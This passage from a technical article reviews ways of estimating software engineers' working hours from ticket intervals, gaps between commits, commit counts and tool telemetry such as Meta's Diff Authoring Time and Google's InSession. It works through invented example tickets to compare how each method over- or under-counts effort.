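Testing these intervals directly requires tickets with both reliable dates and recorded hours, which public trackers rarely have. *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), a post on the software-engineering data blog Shape of Code, notes that the large open-source Jira collections contain only a handful of recorded actual times, plus status changes that might serve as a substitute. An earlier post examined the tracker of LSST, an astronomy project with 26,671 finished tickets, and found the start and end times mostly too coarse to match individual tickets to hours.

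*A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022) describes TAWOS, the best-known collection of this kind, which holds 508,963 tickets from 44 projects. Its resolution time runs from a ticket's first move to In Progress until its move to Resolved, which the paper calls an approximation of the time the team took. Two other fields are meant to capture implementation time and total development time, the latter including review and testing. The field for total development time, Total_Effort_Time, is a proxy built from the tracker's history, not a record of logged hours. The collection converts all times to UTC, so a user who doesn't know where the engineers lived can't restrict the intervals to working hours.

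*On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort in Agile Open-Source Software* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro) used 37,440 TAWOS tickets from 37 projects to compare story points with development time. Story points are a team's own rating of how big a ticket is, usually on a short scale of whole numbers. Their correlation with approximated development time was strong in only 7% of projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%. Results were similar with actual development times, which is mildly reassuring about the approximation. But the paper tested the story points, not the intervals, and two measures can have similarly weak correlations with story points and still disagree with each other. The paper gives no ratio of elapsed to logged time.

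Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, analyzed about ten thousand tasks that 22 developers at a British software firm worked on between 2004 and 2014. The developers logged their hours, usually at the end of each day, and the firm later supplied the tasks' start and finish dates. Of these tasks, 51% started and finished on the same day. Others took few hours but stayed open for many working days, partly because clients changed their priorities and the firm set the work aside. The firm's software could not record these pauses.

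Some tasks in the same data never closed. One developer kept logging routine work to a task estimated at 14 hours until it had 112.64 logged hours. A long interval can therefore mean that a ticket was big, that it waited, or that someone kept it open to log unrelated work.

Average elapsed time and average working time can also change in opposite directions within one company. *Report From The Trenches* (Houékpétodji, Anquetil and colleagues, 2021) followed a firm whose ticket database stores both the dates and the hours spent. The average working time per ticket dropped in 2020 and 2021, while the average time from opening to closing dropped in 2020 but rose slightly in the first four months of 2021. The firm was reorganizing its teams and moving to remote work at the time, so the change in the ratio of working time to elapsed time has several possible causes. An evaluator with only the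 dates would have missed that the tickets were taking fewer hours.

Elapsed time can vary widely for the same amount of work, even across whole projects, where differences between single tickets should partly average out. In one detailed data set, Shape of Code found that projects with the same number of person-hours differed by an order of magnitude in elapsed days.

### Why dividing by a constant does not help

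An evaluator who knows that intervals are too long may be tempted to divide them all by a typical ratio. Some agile teams do something similar in planning, and *The CESAW dataset* (2021) mentions a "load factor" of about 2.5 for converting days of effort into ideal time. Dividing does bring the average down to a sensible level. For a time-weighted score, though, it changes nothing. If Eᵢ is the elapsed time of ticket i and c the constant, the score becomes

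S = Σ (Eᵢ/c) pᵢ / Σ (Eᵢ/c) = Σ Eᵢpᵢ / Σ Eᵢ

and c cancels. The score is exactly what it would have been with the raw intervals as weights.

Dividing a ticket's elapsed time Eᵢ by a constant c gives an effort estimate of wᵢ × rᵢ/c, where wᵢ is the actual effort and rᵢ = Eᵢ/wᵢ is the ratio of elapsed time to effort. The estimate is right only for tickets where rᵢ = c, so its accuracy depends on how that ratio varies between tickets.

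The ratio of open-to-merge time to effort is probably higher for small changes, because they can wait overnight just as large ones can. Suppose an engineer opens the pull request for one of the invented half-hour documentation updates from the first section on Monday at 15:00, and a colleague merges it on Tuesday at 10:00. The open-to-merge interval is 19 hours, 38 times the effort. Dividing by 7.6, the correct ratio for the invented bug fix, gives 2.5 hours instead of half an hour. If this happened with all nine updates, they would have 76% of the weight in the set instead of their true share of 39%.

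A better correction would treat waiting as a separate amount, with E = q + kw, where q is a typical wait and k is the ratio of the remaining elapsed time to hours worked. The evaluator could fit q and k to a sample of tickets with known hours. This would remove the average bias against large tickets, but not the variation in waits between tickets, which depends on who was available to review and how many other changes were waiting. Subtracting each ticket's own review latency is more promising, where it can be calculated from the review events.

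### Where an interval is still usable

An interval is an upper bound on one person's effort if it begins before the work does. Ticket duration usually does, and so does the time from In Progress or the first commit to the merge if the engineer didn't start earlier. This bound helps catch errors in other methods. If a language model estimates that a ticket took 12 hours but only 3 hours passed between its creation and the merge, the estimate is too high for a single engineer, unless the work began before anyone wrote the ticket.

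The bound applies to one person only. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) draws on time logs that count a 30-minute design review with three participants as 90 minutes of effort. Counting only working hours also makes the bound less safe than counting all hours, because people work in the evening. At the company He and colleagues studied, activity outside each developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of recorded events as AI use spread.

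Elapsed intervals can rank two tickets by effort only when the intervals differ by a larger factor than the team's ratios of interval to effort do. If those ratios lie between 2 and 10, a ticket whose interval is more than five times another's must have taken more effort, but a smaller difference doesn't show which of the two took more. The comparison is fairest within one team and period, in working hours and with review latency subtracted. It also needs clock times, because with dates alone half of the tasks in Jones and Cullum's data would tie at one day, whether they took 30 minutes or 7 hours.

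Elapsed time is closest to working time for very short tickets, because an engineer can finish them without a night, a meeting or a review in between. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 108 tickets that security analysts handled with an AI assistant. The system timed each ticket from when an analyst loaded it until the analyst closed it. The median was 11.5 minutes and the middle half lay between 7.3 and 27.9 minutes, which is plausible as working time. But the longest took about five days because an analyst had left the ticket open, so the paper treats the measure as an upper bound on effort.

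That measure depends on a start time that a program records when the work begins. Engineering tickets seldom have one, and a pull request that merges 30 minutes after opening may have taken a day to write. The measure is safer for a ticket that someone moved to In Progress at 10:00 and merged at 11:00 the same day, if the team's status changes have passed the checks in the previous section. Counting the full hour as effort may overstate it by half an hour. That error matters little next to tickets of a day or more, but such errors can add up in a set made mostly of small fixes.

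## Estimating active hours from the gaps between commits

For most of an elapsed interval, nobody was working on the ticket. The gaps between one engineer's commits help to exclude that time, because a short gap is probably work and a long one probably includes a night, a meeting or another task. Several methods estimate hours from these gaps. They treat short gaps in much the same way, and nearly all of the difference between their estimates for a single ticket comes from how they treat long ones.

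### The session method

The simplest method groups commits into sessions:

1. Take one person's commits and sort them by author date.
2. Measure the gap between each commit and the one before it. If the gap is no longer than the gap limit, the two commits belong to the same session. If it is longer, a new session begins.
3. Add up the gaps inside each session.
4. Add the opening credit once per session, for the work that led up to its first commit.
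5. Add up the sessions.

With a gap limit of two hours and an opening credit of two hours, engineer A's five commits on the invented ticket form three sessions:

| Day | Commits | Gaps in the session | Opening credit | Estimate | A's actual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 15:10, 16:40 | 1 h 30 min | 2 h | 3 h 30 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Tue | 11:00 | 0 | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h 10 min |
| Wed | 14:30, 15:00 | 30 min | 2 h | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 40 min |
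| Thu | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 min |
| Total | | 2 h | 6 h | 8 h | 6 h 25 min |

The estimate of 8 hours is 25% above A's actual effort, which is much closer than the elapsed intervals. It leaves out engineer B's 35 minutes, because reviewers usually don't commit anything. Some of the errors cancel, since the estimate credits too much time on Monday and Wednesday but is 10 minutes short on Tuesday and misses Thursday's work.

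### What the two settings do

If G is the total of the gaps inside sessions, n the number of sessions and c the opening credit, the estimate is

T = G + n × c

On the invented ticket, G is only 2 hours, so the credit supplies 6 of the 8 hours. Changing the settings gives these results:

| Gap limit | Sessions | Credit 25 min | Credit 1 h | Credit 2 h | Credit 5 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 4 | 2 h 10 min | 4 h 30 min | 8 h 30 min | 20 h 30 min |
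| 2 h or 4 h | 3 | 3 h 15 min | 5 h | 8 h | 17 h |
| 20 h | 2 | 21 h 10 min | 22 h 20 min | 24 h 20 min | 30 h 20 min |

Any limit from 90 minutes to just under 18 h 20 min produces the same three sessions. A longer limit counts a night as work. Within the sensible range, the limit makes little difference, but each extra hour of credit adds three hours to the ticket's estimate.

These settings are not extreme. According to Ecosyste.ms' page on *git-hours*, a free program that applies the session method, the limit and the credit both default to two hours. The page suggests a four-hour limit for people who rarely commit and a five-hour credit for people who work that long before their first commit of the day. It warns that the results may not be accurate enough for billing. *Jikyuu*, a newer version of the program, also calls its output a rough estimate.

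Similar programs use other defaults. *Git-time* has a limit of 90 minutes and a credit of 25, which gives 3 h 15 min on the invented ticket if a gap of exactly 90 minutes, like Monday's, still counts as one session, and 2 h 10 min if it doesn't. *Gitcount* has a two-hour limit and sets the credit at three times the average gap inside sessions. A's two such gaps average one hour, so the credit is three hours and the ticket comes to 11 hours. *Source code for git_timesheet.git_utils*, from another such tool, has a default limit of one hour. Including the earlier estimate of about 8 hours, three of these programs put the same five commits at about 3, 8 and 11 hours.

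An advantage of setting the credit equal to the limit, as git-hours does, is that gaps just below and just above the limit count almost the same. Each commit adds the time since the previous one, up to two hours, so gaps of 119 and 121 minutes add 119 and 120 minutes. With Git-time's defaults, a gap of 89 minutes adds 89 minutes but a gap of 91 adds only 25. Any credit smaller than the limit causes a jump like this.

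The estimate also depends on how often an engineer commits. If A had committed only at the end of each stretch of work (Monday 16:40, Tuesday 11:00 and Wednesday 15:00), the default settings would give 6 hours instead of 8. A squashed history with one commit would give 2 hours.

The credit distorts small tickets most. Suppose each of the nine invented documentation updates from the first section has one commit, and its author made no other commit in the two hours before it. Each is then estimated at 2 hours, though the work took half an hour. Together they get 18 hours against 8 for the invented bug fix, or 69% of the total, when their true share is 39%. No single credit suits both kinds of ticket. A credit of 30 minutes would be right for the updates but would give the bug fix only 3.5 hours, while matching A's 6 h 25 min on the bug fix would take a credit of about 88 minutes.

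Large collections of commits suggest that the credit generally makes up most of the estimate. Kolassa, Riehle and Salim (2014), in *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects*, measured the gaps between each person's commits in a 2008 snapshot of 8.7 million commits. The median gap was 1 h 40 min. About 44.8% of the gaps were under one hour and 7.0% were between one and two hours. With a two-hour limit, each of the other 48.2% would start a new session.

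A two-hour credit on 48.2% of commits adds an average of 0.96 hours per commit. The gaps inside sessions add at most 0.59 hours per commit, which assumes that every gap under an hour lasted the full hour and every gap between one and two hours lasted two. Credit therefore makes up at least 62% of the estimated time. Halving the credit would lower the estimate by 29 minutes per commit, while reducing the gap limit from two hours to one would change it by at most 4 minutes. The exact figures will differ at a company today, but the credit is clearly the more important setting.

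The best way to set the credit is probably to have a few engineers record their start times for a week or two and compare those with their first commits. On the invented ticket, A worked for roughly 50 to 80 minutes before the first commit of each session. Other timestamps can replace some of these estimates. If A moved the ticket to In Progress when starting work, Monday's session began at 14:00 and needs no credit.

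### Replacing the fixed limit

The distribution of gaps has no obvious place to put the limit. In Kolassa and colleagues' data, 7.0% of gaps last between one and two hours, and the share falls steadily to 3.8%, 2.5% and 1.8% in the next three one-hour intervals, with no dip to separate pauses within a session from breaks between sessions. The next clear feature is a peak at 24 hours, from people who commit about once a day.

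*Model Contribution Rate Theory* (2024) proposes deriving the limit from a project's own data, using quartiles to remove outliers. It sets a lower and an upper bound and treats any gap within those bounds as uninterrupted work. In the 2008 data, only 59.9% of gaps were shorter than five hours, so the third quartile of all gaps is longer than that. An evaluator who used that quartile as the upper bound without first removing the overnight gaps would count long breaks as work.

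Wright and Ziegler (2019), in *The standard coder*, drop the limit. They model each developer as either coding or not coding in any given minute. While coding, the developer has a fixed chance per minute of making a commit. The chances of starting and stopping depend on the time of day and the day of the week, and a small neural network learns them from the developer's past commits. This is a hidden Markov model, a type of model that infers an unseen state from observed events. It gives the probability that the developer was coding in each minute, and the sum of those probabilities over a gap is the estimated coding time.

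The model often assigns more coding time to a gap of under an hour than to one of two to five hours, because the shorter gap is often continuous coding and the longer one probably contains breaks. The session method with a fixed limit of four hours instead counts a gap of 3 h 50 min in full.

Wright and Ziegler had no record of real coding time, so they tested the model on simulated developers. With at least 100 commits, the correlation between estimated and simulated coding time was between 0.69 and 0.75. With 50 commits it was always above 0.65. The simulated developers worked from nine to five and had a 4% chance of committing in each minute of coding, or about one commit every 25 minutes. A made one commit per 77 minutes of work on the invented ticket. Real engineers who commit that rarely give the model less data for the same amount of work, so the correlation would probably be lower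 for them.

The model also took 8 to 13 weeks of commits to learn a change in a developer's schedule, so five commits on one ticket are far too few. It could still suit a company that has years of commits for each engineer, but it estimates coding time and would miss much of the reading and thinking done away from the keyboard.

### Buchner and Riehle's four cases

A more elaborate set of rules comes from Buchner and Riehle (2022), in *Calculating the Costs of Inner Source Collaboration by Computing the Time Worked*. They wanted to help companies whose developers contribute to software owned by other business units. When those units are in different countries, the company has to work out for tax purposes how much each one's contribution cost. The rules estimate how developers divided their time, and they depend on the gap since the same person's previous commit:

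| Gap since the previous commit | Time assigned | Share of commits |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 h | The whole gap | 26% |
| 6 to 12 h | A mixture that depends on how much of the night the gap covers | 4.7% |
| 12 to 36 h | A share of a working day, based on when people usually commit | 22.7% |
| Over 36 h, or no previous commit | 0.0427 × changed lines + 258.6 minutes | About 46% |

For gaps of 12 to 36 hours, the formula is

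t = (n / N) × D

where D is the length of a working day and N is the number of commits in the whole data set. The number n counts the commits that people made at the times of day that the gap covers. If the gap runs from 19:00 to 11:00, for example, n includes every commit in the data between those clock times, on any date. A gap of exactly 24 hours covers every time of day once, so n equals N and the commit gets a full working day. In the paper's own example, a gap of 953 minutes from 19:14 to 11:07 gets 154 minutes.

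For gaps of 6 to 12 hours, the formula is

t = s × (n / N) × D + (1 − s) × d

where s is the share of the night that the gap covers and d is the number of daytime minutes in it. If the gap covers the whole night, s is 1 and only the first part counts. In the paper's example, a commit at 9:35 follows one at 22:40 the evening before, and the 655-minute gap gets 50 minutes. If the gap lies entirely in the daytime, s is 0 and all of it counts as work.

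Under these rules, the estimate can drop sharply once a gap exceeds 12 hours. With the night defined as 22:00 to 07:00, a gap from 08:00 to 20:00 counts as 12 active hours, but a gap one minute longer counts as less than 8. Stenzel, whose thesis implements these rules, found the problem in the cleaned Porsche Design System data, where the ten estimates that most exceeded the thesis's plausibility limit were all for gaps of 6 to 12 hours. Nine of them counted almost the whole gap as active time, up to 702 minutes.

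Buchner and Riehle developed the rules on 29,000 commits by about 400 developers at a large multinational, covering 13 projects over a year and a half. They evaluated the method only by interviewing two people from the German Ministry of Finance, one from an international accounting firm, and three from the company that supplied the data. The interviewees found it useful for dividing costs, but those from the company doubted that it could give the right time for an individual commit. Buchner and Riehle accept this because they needed only each project's share of the total, and they write that they have not yet determined the error for single commits.

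About 46% of the commits fell under the last rule, which doesn't use the gap at all, whereas about 60% of gaps in the open-source data above were under five hours. One likely reason for the difference is that the company's data covered only 13 projects. If a developer spent most of the week on other software, the commits to that software were missing and the gaps looked longer. Gaps would also look longer if an evaluator applied the rules to only one ticket's commits, or to only one of several repositories an engineer uses.

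### The four cases on the invented ticket

Applying the rules to the invented ticket also requires assuming that A's first commit changed 60 lines and that A had made no commit in the 36 hours before it. The estimate for the first commit is then 0.0427 × 60 + 258.6 = 261 minutes. For the second commits on Monday and Wednesday, the estimates are the gaps since the previous commit, 90 and 30 minutes.

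The other two commits follow gaps of 18 h 20 min and 27 h 30 min, so the result depends on when the company's developers usually commit. If we assume for simplicity that all commits fall evenly between 09:00 and 17:00 and that a working day has 8 hours, the formula counts the working hours inside each gap. Tuesday's commit then gets 140 minutes (16:40 to 17:00 and 09:00 to 11:00) and Wednesday's first commit gets 690. As a rough check, the same assumption would give 127 minutes for the 953-minute gap in Buchner and Riehle's example, for which they calculate 154.

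Stenzel's thesis computes these overnight gaps differently. It counts the commits that anyone actually made to the repository during the gap, divides by all commits in the repository's history, and multiplies by the length of the gap. The results are very different:

| Commit by A | Gap | Original rules (min) | Stenzel's version (min) | Stenzel's version, refitted line (min) | A's actual work in the gap (min) |
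|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 15:10 | Over 36 h | 261 | 261 | 34 | 50 to 70 |
| Mon 16:40 | 1 h 30 min | 90 | 90 | 90 | 70 to 90 |
| Tue 11:00 | 18 h 20 min | 140 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 80 |
| Wed 14:30 | 27 h 30 min | 690 | 1 | 1 | About 120 |
| Wed 15:00 | 30 min | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 20.2 h | 6.4 h | 2.6 h | 6.4 h with Thursday's 15 min |

The original rules estimate about three times the effort A spent. Most of the excess is the 11.5 hours for Wednesday's first commit, because the formula counts every working hour since Tuesday's commit as work on this ticket. Including A's commits on other tickets would reduce this error by shortening the gap.

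In Stenzel's version, the overnight gaps get almost nothing because the formula divides by the whole history. If a repository receives commits at a steady rate, the share of all its commits that fall within a gap is the length of the gap, Δt, divided by the age of the repository, A₀. The assigned time is then about

t = (Δt / A₀) × Δt = Δt² / A₀

In a five-year-old repository (about 2.6 million minutes), the 18 h 20 min gap gets half a minute and the 27 h 30 min gap gets one. The time assigned to the same gap also shrinks as the history grows. An engineer who commits once a day would get less than a minute per day, where Buchner and Riehle's formula gives a full working day. This looks like a misreading of the original, and Stenzel's plausibility limit could not reveal it.

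The match between 6.4 hours and A's actual 6 h 25 min is therefore a coincidence. Stenzel's version gives Monday 351 minutes instead of 140 and Tuesday almost nothing instead of 130.

The total depends almost entirely on the fixed 258.6 minutes that the first commit receives. The 60 changed lines add only 2.6 minutes, and a commit would need about 6,000 changed lines to double the fixed amount. Stenzel refitted the line on Porsche Design System and got 0.0068 × lines + 33.6 minutes, which gives the first commit 34 minutes and the ticket 2.6 hours. With the 60 minutes that Stenzel's code for the uncleaned version uses, the ticket comes to 3.1 hours. In effect, the rule for long gaps is another opening credit, of a little over four hours with the first line and about half an hour with the refitted one.

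The two fixed amounts are probably so far apart partly because of how Stenzel computed the overnight gaps. Both lines were fitted to commits with shorter gaps, which the rules had already assigned a time. In Buchner and Riehle's data, 43% of those commits had gaps of 12 to 36 hours, and many of them would have received several hours each. Stenzel's version gives such commits around a minute, which lowers the fitted line.

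### From changed lines to hours

Line counts give only a rough estimate of working time, but every commit has one, even when its timestamp is useless. Buchner and Riehle found that commits with the same number of lines had a wide range of working times, and concluded that line count alone cannot determine how long a commit took. They still used line counts to assign a typical time to commits that had no better information.

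Bishop and Simske (2024), in *Contribution Rate Imputation Theory*, also use the size of a change when the gap is too long to be useful. Their formula has no fixed amount:

t = size of the change / typical rate

The size can be the number of changed lines, the amount of text changed, or the amount of branching logic added. The rate comes from commits whose time the evaluator can estimate more reliably. Bishop and Simske present this method as a concept and don't test its accuracy. They say it is incomplete without a good way to find the rate.

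Buchner and Riehle's examples show how hard that is. A commit with 462 lines gets 23 minutes, one with 684 lines gets 154 minutes, and one with 70 lines gets 50 minutes. At these rates, the 60 lines in A's first commit would take 3, 14 or 43 minutes. A formula without a fixed amount also gives almost no time to a two-line fix that took a day to find. A formula dominated by its fixed amount avoids that error but gives nearly the same time to every change.

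Wright and Ziegler measured the rank correlation between changed lines and estimated coding time. This correlation is 1 if commits with more lines always took longer and 0 if there is no relationship. It was 0.175 for added and deleted lines together, and 0.192 for added lines alone. Deleted lines contributed practically nothing. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the estimated coding times contain errors.

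They then trained a neural network on 103,000 changes to Java code to predict coding time from the words and symbols in each change. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the estimated coding time, which is modest but about twice the correlation for line counts. Project averages matched much better, with an ordinary correlation of 0.80 across 108 projects. A model like this may be useful for comparing large groups of commits, but it doesn't give reliable hours for one ticket.

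### Person-months from a commit threshold

Another way to avoid relying on the gaps is to count a developer's commits over several months. Robles, González-Barahona and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Development Effort in Free/Open Source Software Projects by Mining Software Repositories*, developed this method for OpenStack, a large open-source project for running cloud services. Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues (2022), in *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software*, extended it to five more projects. The result is in person-months, each a month of work at 40 hours a week.

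The method chooses a threshold θ, the number of commits in six months above which it treats a developer as working full time. A developer with a commits in that period gets

E = 6 person-months if a ≥ θ, and 6 × a / θ if a < θ

With a threshold of 12, someone with 12 commits gets 6 person-months, and so does someone with 200. Someone with 2 commits gets 1.

To find the threshold, Robles and colleagues asked developers how much they worked on the project and compared the answers with their commits. In 2014 they wrote to 1,407 OpenStack developers and received 131 replies. Across all six projects in the 2022 paper, they sent 6,699 emails and received 1,028 replies, or 15%. The best thresholds were 12 for OpenStack, 14 for Moodle, 17 for Linux, 16 to 19 for WebKit, 24 for Ceph and 36 to 37 for MediaWiki. They attribute the differences to working practices, since full-time developers make fewer,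 larger commits in projects with strict review and squashed commits. Some of the thresholds are based on few replies, such as the 24 from Ceph.

The choice of threshold aims for errors that cancel. If the method treats one part-time developer as full time and one full-time developer as part time, the two mistakes roughly offset each other in the project's total. Robles and colleagues therefore chose the threshold where the two kinds of mistake were most nearly equal in number. Their measure of this is

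goodness = 1 − |fp − fn| / (tp + fp + fn)

where tp is the number of full-time developers that the method identifies correctly, fp the number of others that it wrongly treats as full time, and fn the number of full-time developers that it misses. At a threshold of 12, OpenStack's goodness was 0.979, which is close to the maximum of 1.

At this threshold, the method still misclassified about a quarter of the developers, although its total number of full-time developers was only one too low. The OpenStack survey had 37 full-time developers and 54 others. Together with the goodness of 0.979, the difference of one implies that the method missed 12 of the 37 and wrongly counted 11 of the 54 as full-time.

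The size of the error in the project totals is unknown because open-source projects rarely keep timesheets. The 2014 paper says that it cannot calculate a margin of error. As an example, it assumes an error of 20% for full-time developers and 100% for everyone else, which would put the total off by around 25%, since full-time developers make about 90% of the commits. Within the plausible range, the choice of threshold has a smaller effect. OpenStack's total is 8,655 person-months at a threshold of 12 and 9,683 at 9, a difference of 12%.

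OpenStack members told the researchers that the results sounded reasonable. However, the researchers estimated recent effort at about 440 full-time developers, while the project's foundation estimated that over 250 people worked on it professionally. Part-time contributors could explain some of the difference, but the comparison is a loose check.

Errors that cancel over a project don't cancel on one ticket because a ticket usually has one main author. Suppose a full-time OpenStack developer made 6 commits in six months, and a half-time developer made 12. The method estimates 3 person-months for the first instead of 6, and 6 for the second instead of 3. The combined total of 9 is right, but the method halves the hours on every ticket by the first developer and doubles them on every ticket by the second. Adding more developers makes the total more accurate but doesn't reduce the errors on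 individual tickets.

The method also has no way to divide a developer's months among tickets, and splitting them evenly over commits gives absurd results. Six months at 40 hours a week is about 1,040 hours, so an OpenStack developer with exactly 12 commits would get 87 hours for each one. If the team had squashed the invented ticket into a single commit, a 7-hour bug fix would count as about two weeks of work.

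For a company's own tickets, the useful part of the method is the fixed total of hours. The company already knows who works full time without using a commit threshold. If an engineer worked 40 hours in a week, the estimates for their tickets that week should not add up to 70, whichever rule produced them.

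## Dividing an engineer's time between parallel tickets and interruptions

The estimates so far for the invented bug fix used only that ticket's commits, as if A had done nothing else all week. Engineers usually have several tickets open, and estimating each one separately counts some of their hours twice. The estimate therefore has to start from everything the engineer committed.

### Two tickets in one sequence

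Suppose A also worked on a second invented ticket, a crash in the program that loads the training data, and committed on it on Wednesday at 11:30 and 13:20. The session method, with a gap limit and an opening credit of two hours each, gives the data-loader ticket 3 h 50 min on its own. The bug fix on its own came to 8 hours, so the two add up to 11.8 hours. If the evaluator puts all of A's commits in one sequence before applying the method, the total is 11.0 hours. Only Wednesday's figures differ:

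| A's commits on Wednesday | Ticket | Time since A's previous commit | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | Data loader | 24 h 30 min | 2 h | 2 h |
| 13:20 | Data loader | 1 h 50 min | 1 h 50 min | 1 h 50 min |
| 14:30 | Bug fix | 1 h 10 min | 2 h | 1 h 10 min |
| 15:00 | Bug fix | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Total | | | 6 h 20 min | 5 h 30 min |

The separate estimate for the bug fix assumes two hours of work before the 14:30 commit, so it starts at 12:30. The estimate for the data loader runs until 13:20, so both estimates include the same 50 minutes. In the joint sequence, the estimate for the bug fix falls from 8.0 to 7.2 hours, which is 12% above A's real 6 h 25 min instead of 25%. Wednesday's share now exactly matches the 1 h 40 min that A worked, partly by luck, because A happened to change tickets right after a commit.

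For the joint estimate, the evaluator runs the session method on one person's commits from every repository and labels each commit with its ticket, or as unassigned if it has none. The time counted before each commit, including any opening credit, goes to that commit's ticket, so no minute counts twice.

The credit should never be longer than the gap it replaces. Otherwise, with a two-hour limit and a five-hour credit, a commit made three hours after the previous one would be credited with five hours.

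Commits that aren't assigned to a ticket have to stay in the sequence. If A had left the ticket key out of the two data-loader commits and the evaluator had dropped them, the estimate for the bug fix would go back up to 8 hours. The same happens when the data loader has its own repository and the evaluator only looks at the one with the training code. Machine-learning teams often split their code this way, so it helps to ask a team for a list of its repositories before estimating.

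The effect is larger under Buchner and Riehle's rules for long gaps. With only the bug-fix commits counted, these rules gave the 14:30 commit 690 minutes, because A's previous commit on the bug fix was more than a day old. With the data-loader commits in the sequence, it gets 70 minutes, and the bug fix drops from 20.2 hours to 9.9. But the data loader then gets 10.3 hours, so the two tickets together still come to 20.2 hours. Putting the commits in one sequence stops double counting, but the rules still give too many hours to nights and days without commits.

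This kind of overlap is probably normal. *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on* (2020) shows a few days of one Facebook developer's work, with several code changes open at once. The developer also did some of the work on a change before it existed in the system.

The rule fails when an engineer changes tickets without committing. Suppose A spends two hours one morning investigating a bug, commits nothing, then corrects a typo for another ticket and commits that at 11:10. The rule assigns the two hours to the typo and none to the investigation. A's total for the morning is about right, but the split is badly wrong. Errors like this overstate the time spent on tickets with frequent commits and understate it on tickets that consist mostly of reading and debugging. Other timestamps can reduce the error. If A commented on the bug's ticket at 10:55, the evaluator can add the comment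 to the sequence as an event, and the rule then assigns most of the morning to the bug.

### Meta's Diff Authoring Time

Meta applies the same rule with much better data. Its metric, Diff Authoring Time (DAT), measures the active time engineers spend on a diff, which is Meta's equivalent of a pull request. Beller and colleagues describe the two kinds of records it needs. The operating system logs which application window is in front and whether the engineer is using the mouse or keyboard. A plugin in the code editor logs every commit and amendment, including those made from the command line. DAT then matches the two:

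1. It divides the engineer's activity into work sessions and leaves out periods without mouse or keyboard input.
2. It assigns each session to the next commit, because whatever the engineer changed since the last commit will be part of the next one. If the engineer takes a coffee break halfway, the sessions on both sides go to the same commit and the break doesn't count.
3. It ignores events that only load an existing commit, such as the one that occurs automatically when the editor opens.
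4. It drops any session that no commit follows.
5. It adds up the sessions for all the commits in a diff.

Step 1 depends on how long a pause must last to count as inactivity. Beller and colleagues say they set this cut-off in line with earlier research, but they don't give it in minutes.

Some tools have no connection to commits, such as a web page for running database queries or a separate terminal window. If an engineer used one of these in the few minutes before a session that DAT has already matched to a diff, DAT assigns that time to the same diff, provided the tool is on a list of coding tools that Meta checked by hand. This rule will sometimes pick up unrelated work, so people who use the metric can choose whether to include it.

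Only one window can be in front at a time, so the same minute never counts toward two diffs by one author. Meta can therefore check that a person's total diff authoring time (DAT) doesn't exceed 24 hours in a day or the total time that person spent in coding tools. If it does, there is a mistake in the data or the matching. An evaluator can also run the 24-hour check on estimates from commit gaps.

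In one of several tests of DAT, Meta researchers recorded the screens of developers working on about 20 diffs from start to finish, wrote down what the developers did, and compared the times with DAT second by second. They chose the developers and diffs at random within groups, so that the sample included small diffs and a range of programming languages and roles. DAT's average accuracy was over 90%. In later rounds, when the observers' notes and DAT disagreed, the video often showed that DAT was right. Developers sometimes switched windows in under a second, and the observers lost track.

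This result is good but probably slightly overstated. The team used the same kind of comparison to adjust the metric's settings, including the inactivity cut-off, so the recordings weren't an entirely independent test. Screen recordings also can't show work away from the screen, so the 90% describes how well DAT measures time at the computer.

Meta also asked developers how long a diff had taken them right after they finished it, and received answers for 968 diffs. The developers' figures were slightly higher than DAT across the whole range of times. This fits with DAT being a minimum, although two sets of times can have similar distributions and still disagree about individual diffs. DAT covered more than 95% of the diffs it was supposed to cover.

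DAT misses meetings, sketching and whiteboard work. It is also too low for developers who write code in an editor that Meta doesn't support and then paste it in. On the invented bug fix, it would exclude Monday's 20-minute interruption if A left the keyboard, which no commit-based method can do. But it would probably also miss the 30 minutes A spent watching a test run and, because no commit followed, the 15 minutes on Thursday if A spent them in the editor. The estimate would then be 5 h 40 min, about 12% below A's real effort.

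A team can't collect this data after the fact. Google's approach is easier to imitate because it relies on logs that tools already keep. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes InSession, which combines events from dozens of tools, including code search, documentation, builds and code review. InSession groups events into one session if they happen on the same day, no more than 10 minutes apart, and concern the same proposed code change. A session can also include events that don't belong to any particular change.

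To test InSession, 25 Google engineers kept a diary for a day. Jaspan and colleagues compared the diaries with the logs, using a score that runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement:

| Activity | Agreement with diaries |
|---|---|
| Email | 0.84 |
| Code review | 0.81 |
| Meetings | 0.74 |
| Investigation (reading documentation) | 0.70 |
| Coding | 0.69 |
| Development activity of any kind | 0.45 |

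The worst mismatches came from tools without logs, unrecorded meetings, multitasking, and forgotten diary entries. The scores measure whether the logs and diaries agree on the kind of activity, not whether InSession assigned the time to the right code change.

Most companies have nothing like InSession, but many have some of the data it uses, such as build logs, test logs and the editing history of internal documents. Each extra event shortens the gaps the evaluator has to guess about. How far back the logs go will vary; Google, for example, deletes data on individuals after three years.

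Some companies may only have daily totals of engineers' time. *Mind the Gap* (2020) used Microsoft telemetry that totaled the time an engineer spent each day on coding, debugging, reviewing and other activities, across a desktop and a laptop. Daily totals don't show how the time was divided between tickets, but they can cap the hours that commit gaps assign to one person in a day.

### Timesheet Assistant: hours from the size of a change

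A different way around the problem of parallel tickets is to ignore the order of events and estimate each ticket from what changed. IBM tried this around 2010 with a tool called Timesheet Assistant, which was meant to help developers fill in their timesheets. *Intelligent Timesheet Assistance*, a patent application with a priority date of July 2010, describes a system of the same kind. It looks up all the work items a developer handled in a period and collects facts about each one:

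- the type of work, since a bug fix may take longer than a new feature with the same number of changed lines
- the size of the change and of the files it touches
- the complexity of the code, for instance how many branches it contains
- the type of file, since a line in a settings file usually takes less time than a line of program code
- the developer's expertise in the files

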